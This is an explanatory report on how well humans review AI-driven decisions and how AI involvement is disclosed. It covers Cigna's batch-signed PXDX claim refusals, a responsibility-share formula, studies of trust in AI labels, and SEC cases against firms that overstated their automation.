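*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. Laboratory studies may therefore understate what people do at work. But people in pilot projects may check more carefully than they will after years of using the same tool.

Reviewers seem to do best when they have information beyond the AI's suggestion and time to use it. A doctor who was in the room knows what the patient said, somebody reviewing a debt claim can open the contract, and a claims handler may have the full file and ten minutes to read it. A supervisor who is monitoring twelve calls and joins one after an alert has missed most of the conversation and has to work out what went wrong while it continues.

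Companies can also have employees make a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. Green cites evidence that people use the algorithm better this way. The insurer could require this for refusals, but it would lose some of the time that the model was meant to save. Deciding first would hardly be possible in version B, where the employee needs the prompt within a second or two. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that it is difficult to give useful help to people who know that an AI system is right most of the time.

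### Signing without deciding

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on an extreme example of weak review at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones the company accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the system marked the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signed the decision. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

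According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours, whereas a 15-minute review of each claim would have taken 75,000 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the reviews did not keep any patient from getting care because they took place after treatment.

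One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued, and Cigna argued that its doctors had made the decisions because they used the algorithm. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument and let part of the case continue. The health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Drozd held that this wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

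Drozd was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible claim, not whether Cigna had broken the law. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed to continue their arguments over class-action status until March 2027.

PXDX, a list of matching codes, was much simpler than today's AI, but a company could review a language model's refusals the same way.

### A measure of the operator's share

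*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a responsibility share, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of an outcome is due to the operator rather than the machine. The share is 0 if every outcome can be predicted from the machine's output, because the operator has then added nothing. It is 1 if the machine's output doesn't help to predict the outcome at all.

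The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely outcomes give an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome gives 0.

If Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final outcome, the responsibility share is:

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

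H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty left once the machine's recommendation is known. Douer and Meyer's general formula covers everything the machine does, including how it collects and analyses information. It reduces to this shorter version when the machine makes a recommendation and the operator has the final word.

Suppose the insurer's model recommends refusing half of all claims and paying the other half, and a handler overrules 2% of each. The insurer still refuses half of its claims overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the recommendation can be 98% sure of the outcome. The uncertainty that remains is:

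−(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14

Dividing by 1 gives a share of 0.14. If the handler overrules 10% of each, the same calculation gives 0.33 + 0.14, or 0.47. The share is much higher than the override rate because entropy rises steeply at first. A handler who never overrules the model is completely predictable, but even a few overrides make every claim slightly uncertain.

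| Recommendations overruled | Responsibility share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 |

The bottom of the table shows one weakness. A handler who always does the opposite of what the model recommends changes the decision for every customer but gets a share of 0, because the outcome is still perfectly predictable.

A more serious flaw is that random overrides count as much as justified ones. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims, half of them refusals and half payments. A careful handler overrules exactly those 100, leaving no mistakes. Another handler overrules 10% of the recommendations at random, which corrects about 10 mistakes and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180 in total. Both handlers have a share of 0.47.

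In their theoretical calculations, Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the system is and makes the best use of it. An insurer that put its employees' actual override rates into the formula couldn't assume that.

The share also depends on which claims the insurer counts. Suppose its model pays 900 of 1,000 claims automatically and recommends refusing the other 100, and the handler overrules two of these refusals. Across all 1,000 claims, the share is about 0.03. Across only the 100 that the handler sees, it is 1, because the recommendation is always "refuse" and so doesn't help predict which two the handler will overrule. A company could therefore exaggerate its human involvement by reporting only the second figure.

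Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time and assumes stable behaviour. As a result, it can assign the same share to a person who must approve each action as to one who can only stop it, although these are different levels (roughly 5 and 6) on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share with what people actually did. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification.

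Each student worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The researchers also varied how much the two batches overlapped in length, so that half of the students, working alone with the best strategy, could expect to be right about 69% of the time and the other half about 87%. The table gives the calculated share for an ideal operator, the average share measured from the students' choices, and the students' average rating of their own contribution.

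| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The calculation predicted behaviour fairly well except when weak students used the strong system. These students overestimated their own ability and took a share of 0.46 when 0.12 would have been best. They were also worse at telling the items apart than the system alone, so they would have done better to follow the lights. A rating that rewarded a large human share would credit these students for making the results worse.

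A second experiment with 30 weak students repeated this result, with a measured share of 0.43. It also tested an equally capable system with different priorities, which caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. With that system, the ideal share was 0.73 and the students took 0.85. So even an operator with poor judgement may be right to overrule a strong system that is set up to serve somebody else's priorities. For example, a claims handler who wants to treat customers fairly could have reason to overrule a model that the insurer has tuned to avoid overpaying.

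The students' sense of their own contribution closely followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the group averages. They found out after every item whether they had been right. The programmers who stayed confident while missing defects got no such feedback on the defects they missed, which may explain the difference. Claims handlers are probably more like the programmers, since they may never hear that a refusal was wrong.

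The ratings also don't show whether the students would have accepted blame. Most of the questions were about how much they had relied on the system, and their answers depended more on how good they thought it was than on what they had contributed.

### Whether a low override rate means the AI is right

A low override rate can come from a good model or a careless handler. Suppose one insurer's model is wrong about 20 of 1,000 claims, and its handler corrects all 20. Another insurer's model is wrong about 100 of 1,000, and its handler corrects only 20. Both handlers overrule the model on 2% of claims and, if the corrections are split evenly between refusals and payments, both have a responsibility share of 0.14.

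Green criticises guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum override rate by overruling recommendations at random. This objection becomes stronger as AI improves, because a good reviewer of an excellent model should nearly always agree with it.

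Interpreting an override rate requires separate evidence of how often the AI is wrong, and successful appeals provide some. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress wrote to Cigna citing figures showing that patients won about 80% of appeals over denied prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment). Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. If 80% of those appeals also succeeded, they would overturn 4% of all refusals, or 12,000 of the 300,000.

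If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 4% of all refusals were mistakes. The share could be higher because some patients with good cases pay the bill instead of appealing. The 80% figure can't be extended to all refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### Role, powers or effect

A scale of human involvement could be based on the operator's formal role, their powers or their measured effect. The formal role is the easiest to report but the least informative. A scale based on it would rate Cigna's doctors the same as doctors who spent ten minutes on each file.

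The operator's powers are more useful, because an operator who can't see the file or change the decision can't correct a mistake. The time available matters just as much, and in version D it depends on the number of simultaneous calls. But the judges in Green's review had the power to overrule and often used it badly, so an operator's powers show only what the operator could contribute.

The measured effect is closest to what customers care about, but the responsibility share is a poor way to report it. If the insurer replaced an error-prone model with an excellent one, its handlers would have less to correct and the share would fall, even though customers got better decisions. An insurer could raise the share again by hiring overconfident handlers who disregarded the model's output.

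A more informative report would give the fraction of the AI's mistakes that operators catch and the fraction of its correct decisions that they reverse. A company could estimate both by planting errors, as *EduPanel* did. These figures would distinguish a careful operator from one who reverses decisions at random. They wouldn't automatically fall as the AI improved, though they might in practice, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

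These figures would be more useful to regulators than to a customer on the phone, but they could help decide whether the insurer may call version D "human-supervised". Even if an operator supervising twelve calls caught wrong deadlines as often as the experts caught planted errors, 56 of every 100 customers who heard a wrong deadline would never get a correction.

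## How recipients read and react to AI labels

The effect of any description lawmakers choose for a call depends on how recipients interpret it. Supporters of a graded scale assume that people can tell light assistance from full automation. Rules that rely on companies to report their own AI use also need to account for the disadvantages of doing so honestly. Researchers have studied both issues mainly with written text, especially news, and much less with live conversation.

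### Whether "AI-generated" means entirely AI

People who see an unexplained AI label tend to assume that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 headlines styled like Facebook posts to 1,976 Americans. Half were true, and some were written by people and others by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of the headlines' accuracy and people's willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points overall. Labeling false headlines as false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points.

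A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, tested what they thought the label meant. Some saw the label without an explanation, while others first read one of three definitions.

| Definition | What the journalist did | What AI did | Effect of the label on ratings (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not explained | Not explained | 0.10 lower |
| Weak | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Improved the clarity and style | No significant effect |
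| Medium | Chose the topic and provided sources | Wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| Strong | Nothing | Chose the topic and wrote the whole article | 0.08 lower |

The unexplained label had nearly the same effect as the strong definition. When the researchers asked directly, participants agreed most with the statement that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article. But participants who had read that AI only polished or drafted the text didn't rate headlines lower, so people can take the degree of AI involvement into account once someone explains it. These effects were small, and among Americans only the weak definition differed significantly from no explanation.

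An artist whom LeeYouk interviewed described a backlash against an animator who had used AI to adjust colours. The artist argued that a general AI label overshadowed everything else the animator had done. Similarly, customers who saw the EU's plain "AI" icon on a letter that AI had only corrected would probably assume that AI had written it.

### Whether people give credit for human involvement

Telling people that a human took part doesn't always help. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same medical advice. Some were told it came from a doctor, some from AI, and some from both. In the second experiment, the mixed source was described as a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented.

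Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic with either AI label than with the doctor label. The differences were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved. They responded no better to the mixed label, which included a doctor, than to the AI label.

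If the insurer's customers react the same way, the insurer could pay claims handlers to check every message and tell customers so, yet be trusted no more than a competitor whose AI works alone. This weakens one argument for a graded scale, which is that companies would have people do more of the work to earn a lower level.

Other surveys suggest that people do distinguish between levels of AI involvement. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found that people distrusted an AI system working alone most, a doctor with an AI system less, and a doctor working alone least. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, patients likewise trusted AI without human involvement least and people working without AI most.

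The difference may come from what participants could compare. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, each person rated all three arrangements, while in the study by Reis and colleagues, each person saw only one label. A customer on the phone also hears only one description, and may not consider how much worse the alternatives could be.

The wording may matter too. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* found that information about a health professional's oversight was among the details that most increased trust in a medical AI device. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when assured that humans would keep making the decisions. "A claims handler made the decision" might therefore reassure the insurer's customers more than "human-supervised", which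 leaves unclear what the human can do.

### How the format changes the impression

An accurate description can still give the wrong impression of how much AI did. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, tested four ways of showing readers how a journalist and an AI system had worked together. They started from two BBC articles and made two versions of each. In the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote a headline and made small changes of style. In the mostly AI version, it wrote the whole article from the headline. Thirty-two people read the articles and saw each of these displays underneath:

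- a short text describing what the AI model and the journalist had contributed
- a role timeline, with icons of a person and a robot to show how they divided the work
- a task timeline, with icons for five stages of production and further details when the reader pointed at one
- a chatbot that answered a fixed set of questions about who did what.

Readers could usually tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones, but the role timeline led them to overestimate AI's part in the mostly human articles. The odds that a reader would place such an article closer to the AI end of the scale were about 3.5 times as high with the role timeline as with the task timeline, and five times as high as with the chatbot.

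For mostly AI articles, the task timeline shifted impressions the other way. The odds of a more human rating were about 2.9 times as high as with the short text, but the margin of error included no difference.

One possible reason is that icons give every contribution a similar amount of space. A robot that changed a headline looks as important as the person who wrote the article, and an editor's glance at the text looks as important as the writing. The insurer's spoken description could have the same problem. In version E, "a claims handler approved the refusal" takes about as long to say as "an AI model proposed refusing your claim", even if the approval took two seconds.

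A company could therefore choose the format that makes its AI involvement look smallest without stating anything false. Regulators could prevent this by prescribing a format, but would first need to test how people interpret it. The chatbot gave the most detailed information, but participants took an average of 150 seconds to use it and answer the researchers' questions, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the other displays. Few readers would spend that long on a disclosure outside a laboratory.

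### Which uses people want to know about

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists when authors should disclose AI use in a research paper (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*). Respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). They rated each task for high, low and unspecified levels of human involvement.

The average rating was 2.95, but ratings depended heavily on the task. Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses scored 3.54, while finding relevant literature scored only 2.46. Ratings rose by an average of 0.49 if AI did most of the work and the author checked it only loosely, and fell by 0.44 if the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely.

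Moving from high to low human involvement raised the rating by 0.93 points, less than the 1.56-point difference between generating data and finding literature. A scale that graded only human involvement would miss much of what these researchers wanted to know, and so would a list of tasks that left out human involvement. This is some support for describing the task and also mentioning who can step in.

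Respondents also said what a disclosure should contain. Seventy-one percent wanted authors to take responsibility for the work and 62% wanted to know about human oversight, but fewer than half wanted the name of the AI model. These respondents were computer scientists, who know far more about AI than most of the insurer's customers, and they disagreed widely. Still, a customer whose claim was just denied may well have similar priorities, since the model's name wouldn't help them appeal.

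### What disclosure costs in trust

People who disclose that they used AI often lose others' trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this for tasks ranging from communications to data analysis and art, with disclosures from people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the 13 experiments had over 5,000 participants and consistently found less trust in people who disclosed AI use.

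These experiments measured trust in a person who used AI, not in an AI system working alone, so they are more relevant to an employee who reads out AI's sentences in version B than to the automated call in version E. Trust also fell when AI had done only part of the work. Schilke and Reimann framed the disclosure in different ways, made it voluntary or mandatory, and told people about the AI use beforehand, but none of this prevented the loss of trust.

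The researchers attribute the effect to legitimacy, or whether people think the work was done in a proper and acceptable way. That would explain why better wording didn't help much, because someone who thinks a professor should grade essays personally won't be satisfied by a careful explanation of the software. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

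Not every study finds such a loss. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, had 69 people with a background in machine learning rate summaries of research papers. The papers' authors had written some of the summaries, and a language model had edited others and written the rest. About half the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table shows their estimated average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

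| Summary | Readers who knew | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who knew that AI had edited the summaries trusted them about as much as the unedited ones, and strongly preferred the edited version when they saw all three versions together. This is good evidence that some people, at least those who know the technology well, judge light AI assistance differently from full automation.

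The right-hand column isn't a good measure of how people react when nobody mentions AI. Participants who had to guess knew AI might be involved and were looking for signs of it. They did no better than chance, and identified only 3 of 33 AI-written summaries. Their suspicion may have lowered their trust in everything, including human-written summaries. If the public becomes equally suspicious of unlabeled text, disclosure could hurt companies less than it does now.

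### Whether more detail makes the loss worse

Detailed disclosures may reduce trust more than short ones, even though many people want the details. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had participants read short news articles with no disclosure, then more articles with either a one-line or a detailed disclosure. When AI had written much of the text, the one-line version was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed version listed AI's tasks, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

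Participants could spend tokens to see an article's original source. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the news outlet. The researchers analysed results from 34 people.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

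The one-line disclosure had no clear effect on trust. The detailed version lowered trust significantly only for lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2. It also reduced subscriptions significantly when it described heavy AI use. But only 18 people saw the detailed disclosures, so that result could have changed if a few of them had decided differently.

The detailed disclosures also described more AI use. For light AI involvement, the one-line version listed only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. Readers may have been reacting to the additional AI tasks rather than the amount of detail. Everyone also started with the articles that had no disclosure, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference.

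Even so, 22 participants preferred the detailed disclosure and 11 preferred the one-line version. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice with more detail on request, which is the idea behind layered notice. The study also shows how easily people miss a written disclosure, even when told to read it. Of the 40 people recruited, the researchers excluded six who hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session.

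More checking would help the insurer's customer, who could compare the appeal deadline given on the phone with the one in the refusal letter. But customers who check or ask for details haven't necessarily lost confidence in the company. In interviews, more participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them than because they were unsure whether to trust the article.

### Whether labels change what people believe

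An AI label can make a text seem less accurate without changing the reader's conclusions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. The sample was nationally representative, so the results are easier to generalise than most in this field. For about half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

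The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but didn't affect their support for it. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half the participants had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the same label might have less effect today.

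In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase did not differ significantly whether the message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result can't be due to people ignoring it.

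The messages were about policies on which few people had strong opinions, and the label described the AI as an expert, so a plain "AI" label on a call about someone's own money could have a different effect. Still, these results give reason to doubt that a label protects customers from wrong answers. The insurer's customers might trust the company less after hearing "AI" and still believe the wrong deadline.

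*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* suggests a reason. Participants found advice more credible if they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Intuition may not catch a wrong appeal deadline, which can easily sound as plausible as the right one.

Labels may also make people doubt correct information. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the AI label lowered accuracy ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help readers tell them apart. Without labels, participants rated the AI-written headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones. The label lowered the AI-written headlines' ratings by 0.21 points, removing nearly all of that difference.

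### What happens on phone calls

Disclosure can have a much larger effect on a call because the recipient can hang up. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

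That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the calls followed a rigid structure and customers in 2019 had much less experience of talking to AI. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a smaller loss in a later experiment with calls from YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that they were also more likely to hang up.

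The two percentages measure different things, and agreeing to buy something is a bigger commitment than responding to a dispatcher. The drivers also had a reason to stay on the line, because the call might bring them work. The insurer's customer is probably more like the drivers, because the customer wants to know why the insurer refused their claim. But a customer who hangs up won't hear how to appeal, so the disclosure could leave them worse informed unless the refusal letter also explains how.

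Xu and colleagues also found that making the chatbot sound more human, for example by adding interjections, had the opposite effect to disclosure. A company might therefore obey a disclosure rule and win back some of the lost responses with a more natural voice. Customers would then have to remember a one-sentence disclosure from the start of the call while what they heard afterwards suggested a person.

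Industry figures suggest a larger loss than the truck-driver experiment, but they are less reliable. *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) reports that callers abandon about 4% of calls with human agents and nearly 25% of calls with disclosed AI. The numbers come from Answering Service Care, which sells human call answering and so benefits from the comparison. They also don't isolate the effect of disclosure, because some callers may have hung up because the AI gave poor answers.

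More recent field studies often can't measure the negative effects of disclosure. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI sales agents on companies' websites, every agent identified itself as AI, in line with Californian and EU rules. As more places require disclosure, researchers will find it harder to compare how real customers react to disclosed and undisclosed AI.

*Justification for AI Use*, a trial that University of Cologne researchers registered in November 2025, compares opening sentences in fully automated customer service calls. Some customers hear a standard introduction and others hear one with a different framing. The trial tests a justification for using AI rather than a description of how much AI is involved, and the registration doesn't include results.

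None of these field experiments tested a graded label on a call, such as one telling recipients that an employee was reading out AI's sentences, that software had changed the speaker's voice, or that one person was supervising twelve calls. The closest research is on doctors who use AI during consultations, but participants mostly had to imagine the situation. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes the results of earlier experiments of this kind as inconsistent. In some, people accepted a doctor with AI as readily as a doctor alone, while in others AI involvement made the doctor seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

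In the news experiments, labels changed ratings by a few percent of the scale, but we can't infer from this how many people would have hung up on a call.

The insurer could test this by randomly assigning customers to different openings and asking them afterwards who chose the words and who decided the claim. If 80% normally stay on the line, about 350 calls per opening would usually be enough to detect an 11% drop, to 71%. Detecting a drop to 78% would take about 6,500. The difference in response between neighbouring levels of a graded label may be that small, so testing graded labels would take many more calls than testing a yes/no label.

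### Why companies would understate AI's part

If any mention of AI reduces trust, a company has a reason to report the lowest level of AI involvement it can defend. Reis and colleagues' results suggest that trust drops at the first mention of AI and that human involvement doesn't reduce the drop. If so, on a six-level scale like REAL, the insurer would gain a lot by arguing for level 0 instead of level 1, but nothing by having employees do enough work to move from level 5 to level 3.

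Altay and Gilardi's results suggest a different strategy. Their participants rated headlines lower if they thought AI had written the whole article, but not if they knew it had written only a first draft. The insurer would therefore want to avoid the top level, and might have an employee add a sentence to each letter so it could call the letter "AI-assisted". Customers would benefit if the employee also checked the letter, but the label alone wouldn't require that.

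Computer scientists' disclosures show a similar pattern. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 statements from papers at two AI conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. Text editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP statements, although it was one of the uses that survey respondents least needed to know about. Only 2.1% and 2.5% mentioned generating artificial data, the use that respondents most needed to know about.

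Authors may not have been hiding anything, because far more of them probably use AI for editing than for generating data. But almost half of the ICLR statements also listed things AI had not done, which suggests that authors wanted its part to look small. 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for the work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements. One statement, which limited AI's part to improving the language, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions.

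When other companies' calls carry AI labels, a company could also gain more by avoiding one. LeeYouk cites a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels on some images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. If the effect occurs on calls, a rule that labels versions D and E but not B would make customers more likely to trust the employee in B, who reads out the same model's answers.

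An insurer that voluntarily discloses its use of AI may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Requiring both to disclose would reduce that disadvantage. It wouldn't restore trust, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell under mandatory disclosure too. Each company would also still benefit from understating AI's part while its competitors reported theirs accurately.

Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. But a company that stays silent may never be exposed. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a company that cares only about trust does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. In version B, where the customer can't see the prompts, that chance is probably much lower.

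## Whether claims about involvement can be checked

A company that understates AI's part in its calls risks little if nobody can check. Some companies have instead overstated AI's part in their products, telling investors the products were AI and hiding the work people did.

### People hidden behind AI

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking and completed over 95% of orders without intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the 95% figure treated only help from restaurant staff as intervention. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, workers in places such as the Philippines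 and India entered every order, and software read the confirmation aloud. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that the company was reporting this figure to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the investigation. In November 2023, it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a worker's help. Four weeks later, it corrected that disclosure, explaining that the figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version and that every order needed help at most of the others.

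The SEC relied mainly on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which bans raising money from investors through misleading statements. Negligence is enough to violate it, so the SEC didn't have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings. It took the company's poor finances into account and ordered it to stop violating the law, but didn't fine it.

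The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, involves more serious allegations. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In February 2020, a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved, and he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC (2025) alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand. The fund had tested the app with a purchase, which went through. According to the complaint, Saniger also kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly.

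The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025 under section 17(a) and section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, a general ban on securities fraud, over more than $42 million raised from investors. Prosecutors separately charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported.

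Google was more open about its booking assistant Duplex, but only after reporters had tested it. In The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), Google said that a person started about 25% of calls and intervened in about 15% of the rest. A person took part in about 36% of all calls (25% plus 15% of the other 75%). Google gave these figures to the reporters, not in a legal case.

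In one of the reporters' test calls, the restaurant's caller ID showed "Google Assistant", but the caller denied being a robot and laughed. The caller was telling the truth, but the reporters learned this only when Google confirmed it.

People made three of the reporters' four successful bookings. If people start 25% of calls, they would start three or more out of four by chance only about 5% of the time. But two of the bookings were at the same restaurant, and Google said it might use a person if it wasn't sure that a restaurant took reservations. Android Authority (2019) adds that Google used people if the customer's name looked like a prank or the restaurant was in a hotel. So the test doesn't show that Google's figures were wrong.

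### AI presented as a person

The reverse can also be a crime. Phillips (2026), in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, reports that a federal judge sent a man to prison for using AI-cloning software to pose as a streamer. He had tricked the creators of a memecoin, a type of cryptocurrency, into paying about $260,000 for a fake endorsement. The victims paid for a particular person's support and didn't get it, so this would have been fraud whatever tool he had used.

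It is harder to show that a customer lost money because a company exaggerated its human involvement. The patients who sued Cigna could point to health plans that required a medical director to decide, but many customers have no such wording. Securities law was useful against Presto because Presto's investors had paid for automation, but it would do little to help an insurance customer who was promised human review.

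One company could exaggerate both the AI's involvement and the human involvement. An insurer that uses version D could tell investors that AI conducts 95% of its calls and tell customers that people supervise all of them. Both statements could be accurate, but each would leave out what the other audience most wanted to know.

### Why a graded claim is harder to check

One call in which a person takes part is enough to disprove "no person takes part", but checking a claimed percentage takes many more calls. Presto eventually reported that restaurants using its own technology completed an average of 85% of orders without help from restaurant staff. An inspector would need about 50 test orders to have a good chance of telling that rate from the 95% Presto had claimed.

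Test orders could not have revealed the workers abroad, because customers heard a synthetic voice whether or not a worker was involved. The investor who tested Nate had the same problem. A yes/no label is also hard to check when a company hides the people involved, but an inspector can settle the question by finding one of them. To check a graded claim, the inspector also has to agree with the company on what counts as involvement, and then measure it.

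Most scales avoid this difficulty by asking companies or creators to rate themselves, but even honest people may get the rating wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems and wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

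Mixed work was the hardest to remember. When AI had helped with the idea but the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. For example, someone who was right 95% of the time about unaided work would be right only about half the time about these ideas. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. An employee who changes some of the prompts in version B and reads out the rest would therefore be unreliable about who wrote what, at least after a week.

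People also misjudge how they generally use AI. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people who shared their chat histories had correctly named the role in which they used AI most. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that students may hide their AI use to seem more competent, and companies have a similar motive.

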